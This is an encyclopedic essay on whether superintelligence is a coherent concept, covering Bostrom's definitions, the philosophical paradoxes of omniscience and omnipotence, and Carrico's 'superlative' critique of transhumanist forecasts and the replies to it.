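# Whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, and how omniscience and omnipotence enter technological forecasts

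## What intelligence and superintelligence mean, and four ways a concept can fail

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually imagined as a computer program, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea goes back at least to a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, and its usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), company plans and warnings about human extinction all rely on the idea.

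Before asking whether anyone can build a superintelligence, some critics ask whether the concept is coherent. They argue that "intelligence", a word people learned to apply to one another and to animals, stops meaning anything definite when someone stretches it far past the human case or detaches it from bodies, societies and the needs of living things. On this view, forecasters then fill the gap with ideas from theology, and end up turning a clever machine into a mind that knows everything and can do anything. Defenders reply that the concept needs neither a single scale of intelligence nor divine attributes. Much of the disagreement depends on what "intelligence" means, and the word has at least three uses.

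### Three uses of "intelligence"

Psychologists use the word "intelligence" for differences between people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tends to do well on others, such as arithmetic or pattern puzzles, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this tendency *g*. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) points out that psychologists still dispute whether *g* is a real capacity or only a useful statistic. Either way, an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. On the usual scale the average is 100, and a score of 130 is higher than about 98% of people's.

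Engineers and AI researchers more often use "intelligence" to mean success at tasks or goals. Oldenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (An agent is anything that perceives and acts; Legg and Hutter also turned the definition into a formula that averages over every computable task.) The wide range separates general intelligence, which is competence across many tasks including unfamiliar ones, from skill at a single task. Intelligence in this sense does not require an inner life. For the purposes of his argument in *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers deliberately measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a system with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious.

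In ordinary speech, "intelligent" is often a word of praise. An intelligent reply to a grieving friend is a sensible one, given by someone who understood what the situation called for. A chess champion who bets the rent money on a horse may be brilliant and still have behaved unintelligently in this sense. The judgment depends on the situation and on what matters to the people in it. Neither a test score nor a count of goals achieved can settle it, since the goals may have been foolish.

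### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because "all" includes designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also wrote that machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative, so an ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people in both calculation and imagination.

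Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would have experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in Bostrom's view they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

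Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and later writers repeat this wording. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adopts the definition and contrasts a superintelligence with a "savant", a computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are savants. The paper illustrates the contrast with a made-up chart of 20 domains, in which the savant beats a human in two and the superintelligence beats a human in all but three. That seems a fair reading of "virtually all", which allows for a handful of things at which people are as good or better.

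The definition also leaves open how much "greatly" means, whose interest counts in "of interest", and whether "humans" means the average person, the best specialist or a whole organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses large groups of experts as the comparison. "Cognitive" is a little clearer. When Fitch asked Bostrom what the word covered, in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom included understanding what other people are thinking and trying to do, but excluded caring about them. He said "empathy" conflates the two, although psychopaths often have the understanding without the concern. His definition therefore describes performance, as the engineers' use of "intelligence" does, and a superintelligence in his sense could use its abilities to do great harm.

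### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions of them.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A person who thought a thousand times faster, but otherwise in the same way, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. This form extends a familiar difference between people, since some already think faster than others. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so extra speed with no other relevant change adds no intelligence. The speeded-up person is therefore a superintelligence in Bostrom's terminology but not in Chalmers's. Bostrom has a practical reason for including her. He told Fitch that a machine able to do everything people do, only much faster, would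 already be enough to reshape the world on a massive scale.

Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised as firms and research fields already are, whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom excluded such organisations in 1998, but the later definition would include one that far outperformed everything that exists today, including other organisations. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that adding minds differs from adding speed because the work has to be split into parts that can run in parallel, and communication between the parts takes effort. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel may be only a bit quicker than one.

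A quality superintelligence is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". This is a separate form because it doesn't require unusual speed. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* warns that an AI limited by its hardware to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. It is harder to say what this form extends. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. We can time the baker and count the cakes, but we need a standard of quality to judge whether the cakes are better.

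Bostrom offers comparisons instead of a standard. According to the same guide, he points to the differences between other animals and humans, and between people who have a particular cognitive capability and people who lack it. Chalmers similarly sets superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The reader has to take a gap observed below the human level and imagine a similar one above it, where nobody has any experience. *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor, especially since a system's quality can improve in different ways.

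The question of whether superintelligence is a coherent concept is therefore mostly about quality superintelligence. Speed and collective superintelligence may be very hard to build, but one can describe them by starting with a human mind and making it faster or adding more minds. The definition of quality superintelligence, however, contains "smarter", the word critics want explained.

### Omniscience and omnipotence

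Omniscience is knowing all truths, or all that can be known. Omnipotence is being able to do anything, or anything that is logically possible. (The second half of each definition is there because philosophers have found paradoxes in the first.)

Neither omniscience nor omnipotence appears in Good's definition or in Bostrom's. Bostrom told Fitch that any knowledge a mortal can have is partial, and that a superintelligence would simply know many more things, particularly about powerful technologies and how to use them. He placed literal omnipotence far beyond any system that people can build, as a concept that "belongs more to theology". Genewein and colleagues also deny that superintelligence has either attribute, arguing that physics and the theory of computation limit every system. These denials do not fully answer the critics, who object partly to what forecasters do after giving the definition.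 An author can define superintelligence modestly and, some chapters later, rely on a machine that never fails to foresee or obtain anything.

### Four charges of incoherence

People who call superintelligence incoherent may have any of four complaints in mind.

A concept is **contradictory** when it conflicts with itself. "The largest whole number" is contradictory because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one. A careless definition of superintelligence could fail in the same way. If a superintelligence had to beat every human at every game, it could not exist, because a careful human can always force a draw at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky avoids this problem in *Superintelligent* (2016) by requiring that, in each cognitive domain, the system be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, which means that nothing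 could do better. A system that plays noughts and crosses perfectly meets this requirement for the game even when a human draws with it.

**Indeterminate** concepts have no such conflict, but nothing determines when they apply. Some people are politer than others, but nobody can say what would make Anna twice as polite as Ben. Observing them for longer would not help, because there is no rule for doubling politeness. Ordinary vagueness is milder. No exact number of hairs makes a beard, but many beards are clear cases. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, comes close to alleging indeterminacy when it complains that he never offers a definition of intelligence "amenable to quantification".

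A concept is **context-bound** if it makes sense only in its original setting. "Checkmate" has an exact meaning in chess, which has kings and rules for moving pieces, but a shark can checkmate a seal only figuratively. Some researchers, whom Oldenburg and colleagues call pluralists, think of intelligence in this way. Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks would be a better guide. Pluralists conclude that intelligence is a collection of capacities, each tied to a kind of creature and a kind of environment. In the strongest form of the view, ranking different kinds of system by their intelligence is a category error, a mistake about what sort of thing one is measuring.

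An **equivocal** concept changes meaning within an argument. For example, someone might argue that money is safe in a bank, a river has a bank on either side, and so money is safe beside a river. Both premises are true and "bank" has a clear meaning in each, but the meanings differ, so the conclusion doesn't follow. An argument about AI could make the same mistake by using all three senses of "intelligence" in turn. It might say that a machine that outscores everyone on mental tests is extremely intelligent, that being extremely intelligent, it can achieve almost any goal, and that anything so intelligent will surely see which goals are worth having. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how he treats the nature of intelligence.

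Answering one of these charges may leave another unanswered. A numerical scale of intelligence that everyone could apply would remove the indeterminacy, but a pluralist could still say that the numbers mean nothing outside the setting where people developed the scale. Unlike the others, equivocation is a fault of arguments. A writer can avoid it by using the word in one sense throughout, but the argument may then no longer support its conclusion.

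### Coherence and feasibility

The four charges are different from the claim that superintelligence is unlikely or impossible to build. Physicists can explain why a perpetual motion machine is impossible because they understand very well what it would have to do. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that undersupported assumptions about growth underlie the prediction that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His objection would stand even if all four charges were false.

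Chalmers addresses the feasibility of superintelligence and the coherence of the concept separately in the same paper. On feasibility, he grants that physical law probably stops speed and intelligence from growing without end, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. On coherence, he says that his argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence and on its being comparable between systems, since otherwise the notion of a machine beyond human level "does not even make sense". He adopts this as a simplifying assumption and promises to consider later how the argument might do without it. A series of machines that improved one another at a steady pace would count against Thorstad's doubts about growth, but it would support Chalmers's assumption only if there were already some reason to think that the improvements were all in one comparable thing.

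## Omniscience and omnipotence: the paradoxes and the repaired definitions

Philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries over whether any being could know everything or do anything. Typically, a critic derives a contradiction from a simple definition, a defender narrows the definition to remove the contradiction, and the critic asks whether the narrower definition still describes omniscience or omnipotence.

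### Omnipotence and the paradox of the stone

The broadest definition of omnipotence is the power to bring about anything, including the impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* entry, Descartes seems to have held this view, while Aquinas and Maimonides thought it incoherent. The argument against it is that if an agent could make a shapeless cube, a shapeless cube could exist, which is impossible. The contemporary philosopher Earl Conee defends the definition, but he has to deny that having the power to do something implies that doing it is possible.

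The paradox of the stone is harder to dismiss, because making a heavy stone doesn't sound impossible. Suppose that Jane is omnipotent.

1. Either Jane can make a stone that she cannot move, or she can't.
2. If she can, there is something she cannot do, which is to move that stone.
3. If she can't, there is again something she cannot do, which is to make it.
4. So there is something Jane cannot do, and she is not omnipotent after all.

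The usual answer is that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible. How this helps depends on whether Jane could ever stop being omnipotent. If she couldn't, "a stone that Jane cannot move" describes an impossible object, like the shapeless cube, and failing to make one is not a lack of power. If she could, she can make the stone, move it, and later give up her omnipotence, after which she cannot move it. She meets each of the paradox's requirements, but at different times.

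This deals with the stone paradox, but it is less clear what an omnipotent agent must still be able to do. Requiring the power to bring about anything logically possible is too strong. It is logically possible that a raindrop fell yesterday, but if nobody has power over the past, nobody can now bring that about. It is also logically possible that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists. An ordinary person might bring this about by making a snowflake fall in a world without omnipotent agents, but an omnipotent agent could not.

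A natural correction is to require only that an agent can do whatever it is possible for that agent to do. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagined a man, McEar, who is by nature unable to do anything except scratch his ear. McEar can do everything it is possible for him to do, so he would count as omnipotent. The correction appeals to theologians who think God is good by nature and so cannot torture an innocent person, since this inability would no longer count against his omnipotence. However, one can apparently imagine a being that has all of God's powers and can also torture an innocent person, and that being seems more powerful.

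Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz avoid McEar by asking what any agent could do and then excluding the awkward cases. On their account, an omnipotent agent need only be able to bring about things that can happen, stop and happen again without end, such as a ball rolling for seven seconds. This excludes Parmenides lecturing for the first time, which cannot happen twice. They add a condition on the parts of complex events, which excludes Plato's freely deciding to write a dialogue. On one view of freedom, such a decision is free partly because nothing earlier caused it, and nobody can arrange that afterwards. Nagasawa, in *A New Defence of Anselmian Theism*, quotes the philosopher Wes Morriston's complaint that definitions with so many clauses may have little to do with what ordinary people mean by "all-powerful".

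The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also gives a simpler, comparative definition, on which a being is omnipotent if no being could have more power overall. Infinite power is not enough, since a being that could move a feather into infinitely many positions but couldn't move a boulder would not be omnipotent. The comparative definition also seems to allow only one omnipotent agent, because if two disagreed about whether a feather should move, at least one would fail. Richard Swinburne nevertheless thinks that several could coexist. A defender might say that perfectly good and all-knowing agents would never oppose each other, but morality may not settle where a feather should go. The comparative definition avoids the paradox of the stone, but it doesn't specify an amount of power. If no being could do very much, the most powerful possible being would still be omnipotent.

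### Grim's argument against knowing all truths

The standard definition of omniscience is knowing every true proposition, where a proposition is anything that can be true or false. This includes knowing which propositions are false, because "it is false that Paris is in Spain" is itself a truth. In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Grim challenged this definition, which looks more straightforward than omnipotence, by using a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor to argue that there is no such thing as all the truths. Plantinga and Grim (1993) debated the argument in a series of letters, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*.

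1. Suppose there is a set T that contains every truth.
2. Consider all the subsets of T, meaning all the selections one can make from its members. (A set with three members has eight subsets, including the empty one and the whole set.)
3. Each subset yields a truth of its own. For example, pick any truth, such as "snow is white". For each subset, it is true either that "snow is white" belongs to that subset or that it doesn't.
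4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
5. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members.
6. So there are more truths than T has members, and T leaves some out. This contradicts step 1.

The theorem in step 5 is obvious for a set with three members but surprising for an infinite set. To prove it, suppose that someone has paired every member of a set with one of its subsets and left no subset over. Collect all the members that don't belong to the subset they are paired with. This collection is a subset, so it must be paired with some member, *m*. But then *m* belongs to the collection if and only if it doesn't, so the pairing is impossible. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

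Grim concluded that there can be no omniscient being, since what it knew would be a set of all truths, and no such set exists. Plantinga agreed that there is no such set but denied that omniscience requires one. One can say that every proposition is either true or not true without gathering the propositions into a set. In the same way, one can say that God knows every true proposition and believes no false ones.

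Grim responded by restating the argument without sets. If a property supposedly belongs to all truths and to nothing else, any pairing of the things that have it with properties will miss one property, that of being a truth to which its paired property does not apply. Since there is at least one truth about each property, there are more truths than the original property covers. Plantinga replied that the missing property may not exist. If each property is paired with itself, for instance, the missing one would be the property of not applying to itself, which philosophers already distrust because it would apply to itself exactly when it didn't. Grim objected that Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which of these properties to reject. He also thought that calling the missing item a "condition" instead of a property would not help, because there are truths about conditions too, and the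 same argument would apply to them.

Plantinga's most interesting reply is that Grim cannot state his own conclusion, because "No proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. Grim admitted the difficulty and proposed to argue against one candidate at a time, without ever drawing the general conclusion. Plantinga answered that even these arguments would have premises about all propositions, so if the arguments worked, their premises could not all be true.

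Plantinga and Grim did not settle whether Grim's Cantorian argument against omniscience succeeds. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor’s Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and calls the argument self-referentially incoherent. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, instead denies that "being a truth" is a legitimate sortal property, roughly a property that sorts things into a kind whose members can be counted. Grim, in *The Being That Knew Too Much*, insists that at least three of his four main arguments against omniscience succeed, but gives the Cantorian one "a more complicated status".

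Plantinga's first reply is enough to answer the version of the argument that uses sets. The version without sets is a real puzzle about the word "all", but Plantinga and Grim agree that it is no special problem for theology. Anyone who rejects omniscience because of it must also give up the claim that every proposition is true or not true. Plantinga concedes that redefining omniscience as "the maximal degree of knowledge" would not automatically help, because there might be no maximal degree.

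### Truths known from one point of view

Suppose Jones is in hospital with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital. He now knows where Jones is, but not that he himself is there. When his memory returns he learns something new, which he would express as "I am in hospital". Norman Kretzmann argued in 1966 that only Jones can know this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* entry explains. A doctor who thinks "I am in hospital" is thinking about the doctor. If omniscience includes everything that anyone knows, an omniscient being would have to be Jones and everybody else.

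The same problem arises with time and place. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, but people who work out where and when they are each learn something different. Someone could know the position of every person at every moment in history and still not know which person she was or which moment was the present.

Edward Wierenga repairs the definition by making omniscience relative to perspectives, where a perspective is a person at a time. An omniscient being knows what is true at every perspective, so it knows that "I am in hospital" is true for Jones on Tuesday. But it needs first-person knowledge only of what is true at its own perspective. This removes the contradiction and seems a reasonable definition of omniscience. However, under this definition an omniscient being does not know everything each person knows in the same way that person knows it.

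### Foreknowledge, freedom and evil

Even if omniscience and omnipotence each make sense, one being might not be able to have both. Nagasawa cites David Blumenfeld's argument that fully understanding fear requires having felt it, which an omnipotent being could not have done because it has nothing to fear. The argument depends on the disputable assumption that one can fully understand a feeling only through experience. Dale Carrico, a critic of futurism, uses conflicts between omniscience and omnipotence to argue against forecasts of superintelligence.

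The older conflict is between knowledge of the future and freedom. In a simple version of the argument, if God knows that Jones will mow his lawn tomorrow, then Jones must mow it, and so he isn't free. Aquinas pointed out that this doesn't follow. It is necessarily true that if God knows Jones will mow, then Jones will mow, but that doesn't make the mowing itself necessary. In the same way, "if Ann knows it's raining, then it's raining" is necessarily true, even though it didn't have to rain.

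Nelson Pike's 1965 version is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out developments of it that assume God cannot be mistaken and rely on three principles. These are that nobody can now change a fact about the past, that anything that follows logically from a fact fixed in this way is also fixed, and that nobody can make a fixed fact false. Suppose that eighty years ago God believed that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow. That belief is now a fixed fact about the past, and since God cannot be mistaken, it follows that Jones will mow. So the mowing is fixed too, and Jones cannot avoid it.

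Swinburne suggests that similar reasoning applies to God's own acts. If God has always known that he will send rain on Friday, then by Friday he cannot refrain. Yet refraining is logically possible, and even a gardener can decide at the last moment not to water the roses. Knowing one's own future completely therefore seems to take away a power that much less knowledgeable agents have.

Every step of the argument has its critics. Followers of William of Ockham deny that God's past belief is wholly about the past, since its content concerns tomorrow, but they have struggled to say which facts are wholly about the past. Luis de Molina denied that whatever follows from a fixed fact is fixed. Plantinga holds that Jones can stay indoors, and that if he did, God would never have believed he would mow. Boethius placed God outside time, so that God sees all events at once and strictly speaking foresees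 nothing. Plantinga and others reply that it was already true eighty years ago that God timelessly knows about the mowing, so the argument can start again from that truth. According to the encyclopedia entry, none of the objections is entirely convincing, and the most widely accepted response in recent years may be to grant the argument and deny that omniscience covers future free acts. Even without considering physical or computational limits on knowledge, that response narrows omniscience from knowing all truths to knowing all truths that can be known in advance.

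The problem of evil is an argument that no being is omniscient, omnipotent and perfectly good. An omniscient being would know about every evil, an omnipotent one could eliminate it, and a perfectly good one would want to, yet evil exists. Unlike the stone paradox, this argument relies on an observed fact about the world, and it doesn't show that any single attribute is incoherent. J. L. Mackie, one of its best-known proponents, pointed out that it is a problem only for people who believe in a God both omnipotent and wholly good. Some defenders of that belief reply that even an omnipotent being might be unable to create free people who never do wrong, and others that God has a purpose in allowing evil. The first reply again depends on the restriction on omnipotence, because the defender has to show that God could not have brought about a world of free people who never do wrong.

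### The greatest consistent combination

Nagasawa thinks it wasteful to answer these arguments one by one. He starts from Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian who defined God as the being than which no greater can be thought. Most philosophers assume that such a being must be omniscient, omnipotent and perfectly good, and critics attack those three attributes. Nagasawa thinks no good argument supports this assumption. He proposes that God has "the maximal consistent set of knowledge, power and benevolence". He later developed this maximal God thesis in a book, *Maximal God*. If the critics are right that nobody can be fully omniscient or omnipotent, then the greatest possible being isn't either, but it still fits Anselm's definition.

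Nagasawa describes several ways this might turn out. God might have all three attributes in full. Or there might be one truth that he cannot know, while every other possible being misses more. Some lesser being might know that truth, much as a child may know about today's homework when her better-informed mother doesn't. Jones's "I am in hospital" could be a truth of this kind. Most radically, another being might know more than God, but God would still be greater overall because of his power and goodness. Nagasawa doesn't claim that these scenarios are really possible, only that critics must rule them out before they can refute Anselm's definition. If someone objects that a God who misses one truth is less great than a God who knows it, Nagasawa answers that the second God is impossible in such a scenario, so the two can't be compared.

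The thesis is not a complete defence. In *The MaximalGod and the Problem of Evil*, Nagasawa answers critics who say that evil also counts against weaker conceptions of God. Their objection is serious, since a being far short of omnipotence could presumably have prevented many particular evils. A defender could answer it by saying that the greatest consistent combination doesn't include enough power to prevent them, but that would make God weaker than most believers suppose.

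The thesis also does not determine how much knowledge or power God has. Requiring consistency excludes contradictory combinations of attributes, but many consistent ones may remain, some with more knowledge and others with more power. Choosing the greatest requires a way of weighing one attribute against another. Nagasawa admits that it is difficult to compare a being that can perform only three simple tasks with one that knows only ten truths. Millican (2023), in *Nagasawa's Maximal God and the Ontological Argument*, says that full perfection would clearly rank highest, but that it is "as yet indeterminate" how the scale of greatness works below that point.

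Nagasawa can reply that the extent of God's attributes is fixed and only human understanding of it changes, which would make the problem one of ignorance. But this assumes that there is a correct way to weigh knowledge, power and goodness. Without one, two different combinations might tie as the greatest, or there might be no fact about which is greater, and the concept would be indeterminate instead of merely hard to apply. Whether the problem is ignorance or indeterminacy, someone who accepts the thesis cannot work out from the word "maximal" whether God knows what Jones will do tomorrow or could have stopped a particular earthquake. She would first need another argument to establish which combinations are possible and which of them is the greatest.

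## The argument that superintelligence is omniscience in technical terms

The difficulties with omniscience and omnipotence matter to technological forecasts only if forecasters rely on those ideas. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that many of them do. He mainly means transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits. Carrico calls their way of talking "superlative", so his argument is known as the superlative critique.

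### From divine attributes to futurist goals

In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) argued that futurists restate three traditional attributes of God as goals for engineers. He compared this to a child picturing an unimaginable God as an old man with a long beard. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) kept the scheme but changed the term that corresponds to omnipotence.

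| Attribute of God | Futurist term, 2007 | Futurist term, 2013 | Ordinary practice behind it, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Supercapacitation | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Superabundance | Commonwealth |

The change was an improvement, because superlongevity means living for centuries or longer, and someone could live for ten thousand years in a locked cell with almost no power. "Supercapacitation" covers very long life, physical and mental enhancement, and the uploading of minds into computers. The last row is the weakest, since an economy in which nobody lacks anything could still be full of cruel people.

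Carrico says each futurist term gets whatever real content it has from one of three ordinary practices, all of which need many people. Warranted knowledge consists of claims people are entitled to make because others have tested them and come to agree. Consensual healthcare is treatment people choose freely and with good information. Commonwealth is what a society holds in common, and people who want different things have to settle among themselves how to use it.

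Carrico thinks the futurist terms depend on these practices but also obscure them. The term "superintelligence", for example, describes knowledge as something a single mind possesses. If such a mind announced a cure for a disease, doctors would still have to test it on patients, and others would have to check the results. This is a good reason not to confuse a clever machine's conclusions with established knowledge. But it doesn't show that the machine is inconceivable, since it could design the trials and answer its critics as human researchers do.

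### Logic, motives and politics

The critique combines a claim about logic, a claim about motives and a claim about politics, which stand or fall separately.

Carrico's logical claim is that the omni-predicates (the unlimited attributes of God) are incoherent. He says that conflicts between them, such as the one between being able to do anything and knowing everything in advance, reveal an "incoherence in principle" in superlative thinking. Philosophers have ways of answering some of these paradoxes, as the repaired definitions show, so the incoherence is less certain than he suggests.

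Even if Carrico is right about God, his conclusion doesn't carry over to a finite machine. Many whole numbers are larger than a billion, even though no whole number is the largest. In the same way, a system could know and do far more than any person without being omniscient or omnipotent. Carrico himself writes that no technology could deliver "literally omni-predicated capacities". His argument therefore applies only to forecasts that depend on unlimited knowledge or power, such as those that require a machine nobody can ever surprise.

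Carrico's 2013 paper contains a different argument that does apply to finite abilities. He points out that enhancement is always for someone and for some purpose, and always involves giving something up. Training that produces an excellent athlete uses up years in which she might have become something else, and schooling that raises exam scores may leave pupils less critical and less sociable. "There is no general optimization for every outcome", he writes. If that is true of minds in general, "much smarter" is incomplete until someone specifies at what. This version of the charge that intelligence is indeterminate doesn't depend on theology. But Carrico's examples all concern people, who have one body and a limited number of years. They don't show that a machine would have to give up one ability to gain another, or that the losses would matter if it still did better than people at everything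 on the list.

Carrico claims that superlative goals excite people because they evoke the omni-predicates, even when those people deny it. Many of the writers he criticises do deny it. He calls their disagreement "usually neither here nor there", because readers often find things in a text that its writer didn't intend, and writers don't always know why they say what they say. This is reasonable as a rule for interpreting texts, but it makes the claim hard to test, since no denial could count against it.

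The claim also has no direct bearing on whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. Even if everyone who hoped for superintelligence secretly wanted a god, the definition would be no better or worse. But the claim may help explain why an author might slip from a modest definition to an all-knowing machine without noticing.

Carrico's political claim is that superlative thinking distracts people from reconciling their different interests. If machines will soon provide more than enough for everyone, arguments about who should get what can seem like a temporary nuisance. But even a coherent idea could have this effect. The claim also doesn't fit every futurist. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), the blogger dw2 expects AI to make superabundance possible, but argues that the few people who will control the most advanced systems are a danger that deserves as much attention as misaligned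 superintelligence. One blogger doesn't disprove a general tendency, but he shows that someone can hope for superabundance and still worry about politics.

### The dilemma for Anissimov

Some transhumanists welcomed Carrico's list. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* quotes a post in which the blogger Michael Anissimov calls the three goals "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He describes superintelligence as a being "smarter than humans in every domain" and says that creating one could take decades or longer. He thinks all three are "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation keeps progressing, but says that no one now alive is guaranteed to see them.

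Carrico replied that these are not really goals, because they don't tell anyone what to do. In his view, saying "let's live for thousands of years" mostly shows that the speaker belongs to a certain movement, much as saying "let's be worthy of Paradise" does. He argued that if Anissimov simply favours better medicine, software and manufacturing, there is no need for a movement or a grand vocabulary, because almost everybody favours those. If Anissimov instead wants something that doctors, programmers and engineers are not working towards, he cannot claim the authority of their work. Carrico added that being told a superintelligence will one day solve every problem doesn't help anyone trying to fix a security flaw in a network.

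The dilemma is a good objection to vague enthusiasm, but it overlooks goals that are both extreme and definite, such as the eradication of smallpox. Eradication went well beyond what most vaccination programmes had attempted, and aiming for no cases anywhere changed what health workers did. They had to search remote districts for the last few patients and vaccinate the people around them, which would have been a strange use of money if they had only wanted to reduce the number of cases.

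Anissimov's description of superlongevity falls somewhere between ordinary research and empty aspiration. He proposes to find the molecular mechanisms of ageing and counteract them faster than they do damage. That may be impossible, but researchers would know what to measure and could discover that they were failing. His description of superintelligence gives them less guidance. They can compare a machine with people on any particular task, but "every domain" leaves unclear which tasks to include and how to treat those where people disagree about what a good result is. Whether superintelligence belongs in the same category as superlongevity depends on whether someone can say what would count as reaching it.

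Part of Carrico's reply is out of date. He dismissed the organisations Anissimov admired because they had no serious grant money and no standing in any scientific field. Large companies now name superintelligence as a goal, and Google DeepMind's researchers publish reports on how it might come about. Carrico could answer that these companies are doing ordinary software engineering under a grand name, and that their interest doesn't make the idea clear. But he could no longer say that the idea has no effect on what serious researchers do.

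### Prisco's defence

Giulio Prisco, another transhumanist, wrote a "Defense of Superlativity". Carrico quotes it at length in a reply on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Prisco assumes that nothing is supernatural, and infers that bodies and minds are very complicated machines whose blueprints people could in principle discover, reproduce and improve. He also assumes that he is the information in his brain, since he doesn't see what else he could be, and concludes that people will someday be able to upload themselves into longer-lasting hardware. He guesses that this will happen by the end of this century or in the next.

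Carrico objects that a thing can be natural without being a machine. A machine is something somebody devised, and nobody devised the human body. Calling the body a machine makes it sound as if a better model must be possible, which is what Prisco needs to prove. Carrico also notes that information always exists in some material, such as ink or brain tissue, so it is unclear whether a self could move from one material to another and remain the same self.

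Carrico is right that "natural" doesn't imply "machine", but Prisco doesn't need the word. He needs only the weaker premise that if one physical process can do something, another might be able to do it too, or do it better. A more serious problem is that Prisco answers the charge that futurists believe in spirits, when Carrico's charge is that they treat technology as a way of escaping human limits, which an atheist can also do. Prisco's naturalism even gives him a reason to avoid the omni-predicates, because a machine made of ordinary matter must obey the same physical laws as everything else.

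Carrico complains that Prisco ignores the five charges in his summary of the critique. The charges are that superlative thinking distorts public debate, inflames irrational fears and fantasies, encourages cult-like movements, suits elites, and displays in an extreme form what is wrong with mainstream talk about progress. None of these is a charge that the concept of superintelligence is incoherent, so Prisco could have answered or admitted them all without settling that question.

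### Cannon's progressing God

The most effective reply came from Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and transhumanist who agrees with much of the critique. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) accepts that superlativity is "nonsensical and practically detrimental" but denies that transhumanism needs it. Carrico had suggested that without the superlatives, nothing would remain of transhumanism except his own politics of universal healthcare and free choice. Cannon answers that believers who worship a God who is still progressing have given up absolute perfection without becoming secular humanists, and that transhumanists can likewise give up absolutes and keep their distinctive hopes. He also doesn't mind the comparison with religion, because he thinks movements with religious features inspire people more and last longer.

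In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) professes faith in an "omniscient and omnipotent God that progresses in knowledge and power". This is a contradiction on the standard definitions, since a being that knows every truth has nothing left to learn. Cannon means it as a paradox. He regards both the absolutely infinite and the absolutely finite as abstractions that nobody encounters in experience, and he accuses Carrico of "faith in human finitude".

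Carrico found this accusation baffling. He argued that to perceive anything is to pick out something limited from its background, so people experience finitude all the time and need no faith to believe in it. This supports the claim that a mind is limited at every moment, but Cannon hopes that there is no particular limit a mind could never pass. The two are compatible, just as every whole number is finite and yet there is no last one. Neither man settles whether physics allows a mind to keep passing its limits.

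Carrico also said that Cannon had misunderstood the word "superlative", which refers to a way of talking about technology in which people promise transcendence and ask for faith, and doesn't mean "extreme". This protects the critique from Cannon's reply, since people can talk that way about a finite machine. But if "superlative" describes how people talk, the critique is no longer an objection to the concept they are talking about.

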